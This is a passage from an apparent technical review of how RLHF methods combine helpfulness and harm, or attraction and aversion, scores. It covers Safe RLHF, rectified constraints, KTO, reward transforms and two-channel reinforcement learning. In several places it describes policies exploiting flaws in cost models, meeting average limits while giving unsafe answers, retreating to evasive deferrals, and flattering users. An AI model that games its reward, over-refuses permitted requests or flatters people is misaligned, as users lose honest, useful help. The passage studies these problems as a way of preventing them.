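The limit rule subtracts 10 points from the attraction score for every point of aversion above 4. The log-sigmoid rule, explained below, favours responses that are good enough on both scores and gives little credit for anything beyond that. The weighted sum ranks the graphic account first, and the other two rules rank it last.

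All three rules give each response one number. The limit and log-sigmoid numbers can't be calculated from the net value, because the frank report and the deferral have the same net value but get different numbers under these two rules. Both rules need two ratings, but the model doesn't need two outputs, since a developer could train a scalar model to predict the limit column directly. The developer would have to retrain that model after every change to the limit, whereas a model with two heads wouldn't need retraining.

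### A limit on average aversion

A developer can also limit the policy's average aversion instead of the aversion of each response. The goal is then to maximise

average a − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy), subject to average v ≤ d,

where d is the limit. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which acts as a price on aversion. The policy trains on a − μ v, and after each batch of responses the algorithm adjusts the price:

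μ ← max(0, μ + η × (average v − d)),

where η is a small step size. If d is 2, η is 0.1 and a batch has an average aversion of 3.5, μ rises by 0.15. When the average drops below the limit, μ falls again.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the frank report or the deferral, and τ is 1. To keep average aversion at 2, the policy can write the report only 2/7 of the time, or 29%. The best policy's odds of writing the report are e^(7 − 7μ), which must equal 2/5, so μ is about 1.13. Fixing w at that value from the start would have produced the same policy.

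So once training has settled, a limit on the average amounts to a fixed weighted sum, but the developer doesn't have to choose the weight in advance. Setting a limit in points on the rating scale may be easier than guessing a weight of 1.13, and the weight adjusts when the options change. If the reference model wrote the gentler report as often as the other two, the weight μ would settle near 2.1. The policy would then write the gentler report 67% of the time, the deferral 33% and the frank report almost never.

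### Safe RLHF

The closest large experiment, in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), used helpfulness in place of attraction and harm in place of aversion. It therefore tests the method, but helpfulness and harm are only analogous to the motives. The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a language model that gave harmful answers to about half of the paper's evaluation prompts.

Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one pair, responding to a question about how to become a serial killer, one answer gave well-organised advice and the other refused and mentioned the legal risks. The crowdworkers judged the advice more helpful and the refusal more harmless.

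The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model, C, with the loss

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and each s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The comparison term alone would leave the zero point undetermined. The other two terms fix it by pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. For example, an unsafe answer with a cost of −1 adds 1.31 to the loss, while one with a cost of 2 adds only 0.13.

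Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. They repeated the process three times, with new answers and labels each time. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set.

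The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges' ratings of the model rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, gains that correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the moving multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements. This is surprising, since a limit on average cost should end up equivalent to some fixed weight. The best weight may have been one they didn't try, or the moving multiplier may have helped during training, for example by letting the policy become more helpful whenever it was already safe enough. The experiment supports adjusting the weight during training,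 but it doesn't show that no fixed weight could have produced the final policy.

The results on rater agreement are more relevant to collecting two scores. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

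Raters who answer a single overall question have to decide how to weigh one quality against the other, and they can disagree about that even when they see the answers the same way. Asking separate questions about attraction and aversion should remove this source of disagreement too. Agreement might still be lower than in Safe RLHF, because its raters applied written guidelines, and people differ in what repels them.

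Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) followed up in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with a dataset of 166,800 comparisons that includes separate and overall preferences for the same pairs of answers. They fine-tuned three versions of Alpaca on each kind of preference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each fine-tuned model won against its original version.

| Model | Helpfulness, overall preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Harmlessness, overall preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences |
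| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

Separate preferences did better in all six comparisons, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca 1 was tiny. Training used ordinary RLHF for the overall preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the gains could come from the limit or the extra safety labels as well as from asking two questions.

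Ji and colleagues also checked the cost model's zero point by having people grade the safety of answers. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the graders' scale divided unsafe answers from safe ones. A developer could test an aversion limit the same way, by checking whether readers say they would want to get away from responses that score just above it.

### Averages that hide bad answers

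A policy can keep its average aversion at 2 without any response scoring 2. In the example with a 29% chance of the frank report, every patient gets a response that scores either 7 or 0. Easy prompts lower the average further. If 90% of prompts ask for recipes and get responses with no aversion, and the other 10% get the frank report, the average is only 0.7.

A model can meet a limit on average cost while giving unsafe answers, because its safe answers offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe. In another model they describe, the average cost was below the limit while nearly half of the answers were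 unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make that model any safer.

Their remedy is to replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe answers earn no credit to offset unsafe ones. The policy then trains on

reward − μ × max(C, 0).

In practice, the algorithm splits each batch of answers, training the policy only on helpfulness for safe ones and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost for unsafe ones. The penalty μ rises, up to a cap, as long as any answer is unsafe, and it never falls. This is much like the limit rule in the opening table. The cap matters because a penalty that is too low can change which answer ranks first. With a penalty of 2 per point instead of 10, the graphic account would score 20 − 2 × 5 = 10 and rank first again.

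Peng and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged the percentage of safe answers.

| Model and judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | Rectified method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cost model | 41.6 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 | 22.0 | 45.9 | 68.6 |

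The rectified method also slightly raised the average helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. However, the cost model may have missed many unsafe answers. It rated 4% of the new Alpaca model's answers unsafe, compared with GPT-4's 28%. GPT-4 rated answers to a different and perhaps harder set of prompts, but the policy had also trained against the cost model and may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

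Even the rectified average can be low despite rare, severe harms. The average excess is 0.05 whether one answer in 1,000 is 50 points over the limit or one in 20 is 1 point over. Averaging only the worst 1% of answers would give 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. But a developer needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a harm that occurs once in 1,000.

The scores also have to separate severe cases from milder ones. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on answers that annotators had sorted into three levels of severity. It was 93% accurate at telling safe from unsafe answers, but it correctly labelled only 64% of the answers at the highest level.

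### A safety test and an uncalibrated limit

A policy may also meet the limit on the responses it trained on and break it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. They set some prompts aside, train a policy on the rest, and release it only if

average cost + t × s / √m ≤ limit,

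where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter limit, which counts a multiple of the standard deviation as if it were extra cost.

Suppose the limit is zero, the measured average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. With 4,000 test answers, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.10 and the policy passes. With 400, the bound is 0.12 and the policy fails, because the developer can't be confident that the true average is below zero.

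In 30 trials with a permitted error rate of 10%, no unsafe policy passed. If the true rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits from 0 to −12. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF met the three loosest, but they trained only one policy per method at each limit. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged their Llama policy more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

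The guarantee covers only the average cost and assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test with 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing none.

The scale of the cost model is a more basic problem. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the safe and unsafe terms from Safe RLHF's loss and trained the cost model on comparisons alone, which don't determine where zero falls. The same policy could therefore pass the test with one version of the cost model and fail with another that fits the data equally well. The test can show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but the training data don't establish that a cost below zero is safe.

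An aversion limit would have the same defect if the aversion head had learned only from comparisons.

### Repairing bad scores before improving good ones

Developers can also apply a concave function to each score before adding the two together. The function is steeper where a score is bad than where it is good, so improving a bad score raises the total more than improving a good one by the same amount.

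Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such function from a simple goal, that the policy should write responses as the reference model would if it produced only good ones. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/τ), so the reward that achieves this goal is

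log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With τ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller increase is sensible if the reference is already good, especially since a learned reward model probably isn't precise enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

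If the judgements on two properties are independent, adding their transformed scores gives the log of the probability that the response is good on both. For example, a response that beats the references 90% of the time on both properties has the same total raw score as one that beats them 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The total transformed score is higher for the balanced response, because its probability of being good on both is about 1.8 times as high (0.81 / 0.45).

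Attraction and aversion are probably not independent, because a patient who reads the scan report closely may react more strongly on both scales. If so, the sum could still work well in practice, but it would no longer be the exact probability of being good on both.

The log-sigmoid column in the opening table uses references of 4 for attraction and 3 for aversion:

log σ(a − 4) + log σ(3 − v).

This ranks the deferral above the frank report. References of 6 and 5 would reverse the order, with the frank report scoring −2.3 and the deferral −5.0. The choice of references now determines the ranking, as the choice of w did before.

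References also have to suit the prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the differences between responses in a weighted sum, but it can change the differences between their transformed scores. If two responses score 10 and 12 and the reference is 9, their transformed scores differ by 0.26. Subtracting 10 from both scores but leaving the reference at 9 increases the difference to 2.0. Wang and colleagues found that using a fixed reference of zero for every prompt made training worse than using raw scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's own answers to each prompt.

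"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" tested its method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Transformed rewards gave better results than raw ones at the same distance from the starting model. When the model was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. Training on the sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw ones.

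Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took a similar function from economics. The Inada conditions describe the value of a good such as bread, which is enormous to someone who has none and tiny to someone who has plenty. With the settings that worked best, a score r became

ln(1 + r) if r is above zero, and 2r if it is zero or below.

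Raising a score from −3 to 0 is therefore worth 6 points, but raising it from 0 to 3 is worth only 1.4. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score to it. A language model judged the resulting policy against one trained on the plain sum. The new policy won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% of those on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of all harmlessness comparisons.

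The 2026 workshop version reports the same results and tests the two halves of the function separately. With the doubled penalty for bad scores but no flattening of good ones, the policy won 65% of the time on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the penalty, which is simpler than the full function. The models had only 2 billion parameters, and every prompt used the same threshold of zero, a practice that Wang and colleagues found harmful. Neither version compares the two transformations directly, so it isn't clear how much the threshold matters here.

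### Gains and losses in KTO

The name Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) suggests a method that separates approach from avoidance. It refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. In the 1992 version of the theory, the typical person values a $100 gain at 100^0.88, or 57.5, and a $100 loss at −2.25 times that, or −129.5.

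Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply this idea to responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, with no need for pairs. The method skips the reward model and uses an implicit score, r, the log of how much more likely the policy is to write a response than the reference model. Training maximises

D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable responses, and

U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones.

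The reference point z₀ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and D and U weight the two kinds of example.

A developer can therefore make undesirable examples count for more, but the method still learns only r, which is one number per response. Take the earlier case in which the frank report gets 40 thumbs up and 40 down, and the deferral gets two of each. If z₀ stays fixed, the push on a response's score is proportional to

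D × (thumbs up) − U × (thumbs down).

If U and D are equal, training doesn't move either response's score. If U is twice as large as D, training pushes both scores down. U plays the same role as w in the net value, and KTO can't distinguish a response that divides people, or gives them mixed feelings, from one that hardly anyone cares about.

KTO's default settings don't include loss aversion either, since D and U are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. In one test, halving D cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it cut the score to 45.3. They attribute this to most benchmarks rewarding good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest giving undesirable examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

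The original experiments compared KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. The score was still 50.0 when KTO was trained on only one response from each pair. KTO also did no worse than DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the desirable examples and raised D to compensate.

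Later papers treat KTO as an established method. *SLIME* (2026) states that it has been shown to match or exceed DPO, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. Neither paper's description of KTO's merits is a new comparison with DPO, so the case for KTO still depends on the original experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves concluded that no single loss is best everywhere. KTO appeals to developers because it can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and from unbalanced data, which has little to do with having two scores.

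### Refusals, deferrals and flattery

When a rule penalizes aversion heavily, a policy can easily avoid the penalty by saying nothing that could upset anyone. The deferral has an aversion of zero, so it meets every limit. Under the limit rule in the opening table, the gentler report beats the deferral by 8 to 1, but a policy that can write only the frank version will learn to defer.

Experiments on harmlessness show the same tendency. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on raw harmlessness scores often produced the polite deferral almost word for word, telling users to consult a doctor, psychologist or lawyer. The log-sigmoid transformation made this much less common, because an answer that is already harmless enough gains little reward from another referral.

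But concave functions don't always prevent evasion. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept the flattening of good scores but removed the doubled penalty for bad ones, the policy became very evasive. Its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%, and 82% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. This is odd, because both the flattening and the smaller penalty should have weakened the incentive to be harmless regardless of helpfulness. The result may come from an unstable training run, but it is a good reason to measure refusals directly whenever the objective changes.

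An aversion score from readers would discourage one kind of refusal that a harm score permits. The fever advice buried in disclaimers is harmless, but it has an aversion of 6 and an attraction of 2, so all three rules in the table would penalize it. The model could still fall back on the bland deferral unless the developer also required a minimum attraction score, as the log-sigmoid rule in effect does.

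None of the rules protects users from flattery. The praise for a bad business plan has an attraction of 8 and an aversion of 1. If an honest critique of the plan has an attraction of 5 and an aversion of 4, the weighted sum gives the praise 7 and the critique 1, the limit rule gives them 8 and 5, and the log-sigmoid rule gives them −0.1 and −1.6. Changing the weight or the limit won't help, because the praise is better on both scores. A developer who wants the policy to write the critique needs a third score, for accuracy or for the consequences of taking the advice.

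## Learning from reward and punishment through separate channels

All of these training rules combine attraction and aversion into one number before the policy learns from them. A reinforcement-learning agent can instead keep the two separate as it learns, with one running estimate of future reward and another of future punishment. Researchers have tried this with simulated robots and in models of the brain. None of these agents learned from people's attraction or aversion, so the experiments are evidence about learning algorithms, not raters' motives.

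### Two value estimates

An agent that moves through several states has to look beyond its immediate reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, it stores a value Q(s, m) for making move m in state s. When a move earns reward R and leads to state s′, the agent updates

Q(s, m) ← Q(s, m) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, m)].

The step size α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ discounts later rewards, and "max" picks the value of the best next move.

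A two-channel agent first splits the reward into R⁺ = max(R, 0) and R⁻ = min(R, 0), so a reward of 5 becomes 5 and 0, and a penalty of −10 becomes 0 and −10. Each part has its own update:

Q⁺(s, m) ← Q⁺(s, m) + α⁺ [R⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, ·) − Q⁺(s, m)]

Q⁻(s, m) ← Q⁻(s, m) + α⁻ [R⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, ·) − Q⁻(s, m)].

The agent chooses actions by combining the two values, for example by adding them with a weight on punishment. The "min" in the second line comes from MaxPain, an algorithm Elfwing and Seymour published in 2017. Other two-channel designs had different aims. For instance, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) extended Q-learning to two streams to model biases in how people process reward, including biases seen in psychiatric disorders.

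Splitting the reward can help only if the two channels are treated differently. If both use the same step size, discount and next move in their updates, the two updates add up to the ordinary update for R. MaxPain treats the channels differently by using "min" in one of them.

### A warning in three states

Suppose an agent starts at a gate and can walk along a path to a ledge. At the gate and on the path, it can continue or leave, and leaving ends the episode with no reward. At the ledge, it can pick up a coin worth 5 or step off and lose 10, and either move ends the episode. The table shows the values after learning, with γ = 0.9.

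| Move | Q⁺ | Q⁻ with "max" | Q⁻ with "min" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledge, step off | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Ledge, take the coin | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Path, go on | 4.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Gate, go on | 4.05 | 0 | −8.1 |

Using "max" in the punishment channel means assuming the agent will make the least painful move at the ledge, so the −10 never reaches the path. Using "min" means assuming it will make the most painful one. The path then gets 0.9 × −10 = −9 and the gate gets 0.9 × −9 = −8.1, so the agent gets a warning two moves before it could fall.

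The early warning can be too strong. If the agent weights both channels equally, going on from the gate is worth 4.05 − 8.1 = −4.05, so it turns back and gives up a coin it could have taken safely. Turning back is right only if the agent would slip off the ledge more than a third of the time. Halving the weight on punishment makes the agent indifferent at the gate, so the weight matters as much here as it does in u = a − w v.

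A single channel can also spread warnings if it averages over the moves the agent actually makes instead of using only the best one. An agent that slips 5% of the time would then value the ledge at 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25. This warning is smaller but proportional to the risk.

### Policies that guide each other

Among MaxPain's successors, Deep MaxPain replaces the table of values with neural networks, and softDMP softens the "max" and "min" so that a single extreme estimate has less influence. In both, the channels learn largely independently, and the agent combines them only when it chooses an action.

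Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each channel influence the other during learning. Each has its own policy, and each policy starts from the other's preferences:

reward-seeking policy ∝ pain-avoiding policy × e^(ηQ⁺)

pain-avoiding policy ∝ reward-seeking policy × e^(ηQ⁻).

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a shortcut past a wall has a Q⁺ of 1.0, a detour has 0.9, and the pain-avoiding policy takes the shortcut only 10% of the time. With η = 10, the reward-seeking policy takes the shortcut 23% of the time, compared with 73% if it started from an even split. The value updates also use the other channel's policy to weight the possible next moves.

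Wang and Uchibe first used two grid mazes, of 9 × 9 and 36 × 19 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting a wall. Early in training, the policies became overconfident and kept information about penalties from spreading, so the agents took risky shortcuts. Wang and Uchibe fixed this by mixing some random choice into the policy that each channel passed to the other. Storing experiences of reward and punishment in separate memories also made learning faster and more stable.

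They then tested the method, klDMP, on a simulated wheeled robot that navigated three mazes using a camera and a laser scanner. The robot gained 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared klDMP with softDMP and two single-channel methods, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and soft Q-learning, running each method five times.

| Method | Channels | Route length | Collisions |
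| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | one | longest | most |
| Soft Q-learning | one | long | far fewer than DQN |
| softDMP | two | short | fell fastest early on, but varied widely in the hardest maze |
| klDMP | two, coupled | competitive | more stable than softDMP |

Wang and Uchibe present the results as graphs and descriptions, without final collision rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also tuned klDMP's settings for this study but took the baselines' settings from earlier work.

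The best settings, η = 1,000 and a mixture with 60% random choice, raise a further doubt about the coupling. If the robot has five possible moves, the mixture gives each move a probability between 0.12 and 0.52, so one channel can raise the odds of a move in the other by a factor of at most 4.3. With η = 1,000, a difference in value of 0.0015 cancels that increase, whereas reaching the goal is worth 5. The coupling was therefore probably very weak in the robot experiments, and klDMP's stability may come more from other differences from softDMP, such as its separate networks for choosing moves.

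These agents learn to avoid collisions by having them. Wang and Uchibe contrast this with constraint-based training, which tries to prevent failures.

### When the environment changes

The preprint *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) also tested agents with separate "max" and "min" channels in grid worlds. These agents did better than single-channel agents when the environment changed during learning. According to the preprint, separate channels let some learned values grow while others shrink, without interfering with each other. A mood-like mechanism that shifted the balance between the channels also helped the agents adapt quickly. The preprint suggests that separate pain and pleasure systems may have evolved for this reason.

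Separate channels may be useful when the environment changes. Suppose a square that holds food worth 5 also acquires a trap with a penalty of 5. An agent with a single channel gradually learns that the square is worth 0, the same as an empty one. An agent with two channels can remember both 5 and −5, so when there are signs that the trap has gone, it can reduce the weight on punishment and return to the food at once.

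This works only if the agent receives the food and the trap as separate rewards. If the environment adds them up first, the agent gets R = 0. Both max(0, 0) and min(0, 0) are then 0, so splitting the total by its sign cannot recover the separate rewards.

### Opposed pathways in the brain

Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, asked why a brain might have opposed pathways for choosing actions. Their model, OpAL*, represents two groups of neurons in the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. One group promotes an action ("Go"), the other suppresses it ("No Go"), and dopamine has opposite effects on them.

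The model first learns how much reward to expect from each action. The difference between the actual and expected reward, δ, then updates a Go strength G and a No Go strength N:

G ← G + α G δ

N ← N − α N δ.

A pleasant surprise raises G and lowers N, and a disappointment does the reverse. Each change is also proportional to the current strength, so a strong pathway learns in larger steps. Without this feature, N would be a mirror image of G and add no information. The model scores each action as

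β [(1 + ρ) G − (1 − ρ) N],

where β controls how consistently it picks the best action and ρ represents the level of dopamine. The ratio (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) plays the same role as the trade-off weight w. At ρ = 0.5, costs count a third as much as benefits, and at ρ = −0.5 they count three times as much. OpAL* adds a mechanism that raises ρ when rewards have been plentiful and lowers it when they have been scarce.

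Ordinary learners have difficulty when rewards are scarce. Suppose an agent expects every option to pay off half the time at first. If the best option pays off 80% of the time, its estimate rises and the agent sticks with it. If the best option pays off only 30% of the time, its estimate falls below those of options the agent hasn't tried, so the agent keeps switching until it has learned how poor they all are. Lowering ρ helps because N becomes good at distinguishing among poor options.

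In simulations across a wide range of settings, Jaskir and Frank found that OpAL* outperformed Q-learning and a method designed to explore efficiently. Its advantage was greatest when rewards were scarce and there were many options. The model also reproduced some human inconsistencies. For example, people are more likely to accept the same gamble when the other offers are generous.

OpAL* supports changing the weight on costs to suit the situation, but its two strengths are not attraction and aversion. A reward of 3 when the agent expected 5 strengthens No Go, although nothing bad has happened. The two strengths also can't represent strong ambivalence. If both start at 1 and have the same learning rate, each surprise multiplies their product by

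(1 + αδ)(1 − αδ) = 1 − α²δ²,

which is never above 1. G and N therefore can't both rise above their starting values, whereas a torn rater is high on both attraction and aversion.

### What changes with a learned reward

The robot's designers decided that 5 was a reward and −0.5 was a penalty. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero point, so the split between channels is arbitrary until a developer measures one. The model could score the frank scan report, the gentler version and the polite deferral as 1, 5 and 1, or equally well as −9, −5 and −9. The first set would go entirely to the reward channel and the second entirely to the punishment channel.

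Measuring the zero would still not be enough, because even with a correct zero, the frank report and the deferral both have a net value of 1. The split turns both into 1 and 0, like the square with the food and the trap. A two-channel agent would need separate scores from a model with two heads, which would give 8 and −7 for the report and 1 and 0 for the deferral.

MaxPain's "min" also works poorly for language. A policy writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each unfinished response is a state. Almost any opening sentence could continue into something horrible, so judging openings by their worst continuation would give nearly all of them the same terrible value. A harmless opening such as "Your results show" would score about as badly as a threat. Averaging over the continuations that the policy is likely to write would work better, and coupling the channels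 as Wang and Uchibe do is one way to move toward this.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Mathematics problems give language models a reward with a known zero point, because a program can check the answer and return +1 or −1. The researchers call correct answers positive and incorrect ones negative, but a wrong answer need not be aversive. People rarely recoil from an arithmetic slip, and the frank scan report is aversive even though it is true. The experiments can show whether rewards and penalties affect training differently, but not how approach and avoidance work in humans.

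In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only to make its correct answers more likely and another only to make its incorrect answers less likely. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and sampled eight answers to each. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 tries. AIME 2025 is a competition with harder problems than MATH, and PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that train on both correct and incorrect answers.

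| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone raised first-try accuracy almost as much as the standard algorithms did. It also preserved the variety in the model's answers, which matters when the model has many tries. Training on rewards alone reduced that variety, so with 256 tries the model solved fewer MATH problems than it had before training. The differences on AIME are less convincing because the competition has only 30 problems. With 256 tries, the model solved 16 of them after training on penalties alone, compared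 with 14 before training.

The math of a single update explains the difference. At each point in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which it computes from a raw score called a logit. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "6", 30% for "7", 15% for "2" and 5% for everything else. If the model writes "6" and gets the answer wrong, the update changes each token's logit in proportion to the value in the "6" column below. The other column shows the update if the model writes "7" and gets the answer right.

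| Token | Penalty for "6" | Reward for "7" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "6" | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| "7" | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| "2" | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| Everything else | +0.025 | −0.015 |

The penalty raises the probability of every alternative, especially the most likely one. The reward lowers the probability of them all, including "2", which might have started another correct solution. Repeated rewards therefore narrow the range of answers the model gives. How well a penalty works depends on what the model already knows, because the most likely alternative gets the biggest boost even if it is also wrong.

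Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, also found that wrong answers can be useful. They trained one head on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect ones, then scored each option as

positive head's log-likelihood − weight × negative head's log-likelihood.

This has the same form as u = a − w v. Accuracy peaked at a weight of about 0.9 to 1. On grade-school science questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 60% to 66% after training on correct answers alone, and to 81% with the negative head. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even irrelevant answers from another test raised accuracy to about 70%.

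Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already encoded the right answers and that the negative head helped it distinguish them from plausible alternatives. The negative head may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. The model and negative head together can't easily generate answers, so Hamdan and Yuret tested them only on multiple-choice questions.

### Other models and other training methods

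The results for training on incorrect answers alone don't hold for all models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Training on either kind of answer alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than training on both. Training on either kind alone damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without working through the problem when it was trained on correct answers alone. Training it on incorrect answers alone kept moving probability away from likely words until its output became garbled.

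Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem. In their experiments, performance fell after hundreds of steps of training on incorrect answers alone, but not when they gave correct answers a small weight. That weighted method also did fairly well in Tang and colleagues' comparison, beating DAPO, a standard algorithm, on all three models by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points averaged over five benchmarks. Penalties should get more weight than rewards in some settings, but training still requires both.

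Questions without a checkable answer raise the problem of the zero point again. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) scored responses to open-ended medical questions on their format, their similarity to a reference answer and a language model's judgement of their reasoning. They sampled several responses to each question and labelled a response positive if it scored at least the group's average, and negative otherwise. If four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 8, the average is 5, so the first two are negative. Adding 100 to every score would not change these labels, so the rule can be used with a reward model trained on comparisons.

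But "negative" then means worse than the model's other attempts, so the same response could be positive or negative depending on how good the others are. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to rewards with fixed signs because of a similar problem in RLHF, where developers often subtract the batch average from reward-model scores. The frank report and the deferral also have equal net values, so they would always fall on the same side of the average.

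On one of the two medical datasets, training Qwen3-8B on positive responses alone gave the highest score from the language-model judge, 0.783, compared with 0.649 for both positive and negative responses and 0.544 for negative responses alone. But training on negative responses alone gave the closest match to the reference answers' wording, scoring 0.194 compared with 0.147 for positive responses alone.

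On the other dataset, giving negative responses five times the weight of positive ones worked best. Tang and colleagues found that twice the weight was best for mathematics, and KTO's recommended settings usually give desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. The best ratio evidently depends on the task, the model and the algorithm. Some of the differences Zeng and colleagues report may also be noise, since their paper gives two scores, 0.312 and 0.301, for what appears to be the same equally weighted setting.

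The role of penalties can change during a single training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the penalty part of the update at each earlier stage of training moved the model toward or away from the responses it gave at the end.

| Training method | Effect of the penalties |
| --- | --- |
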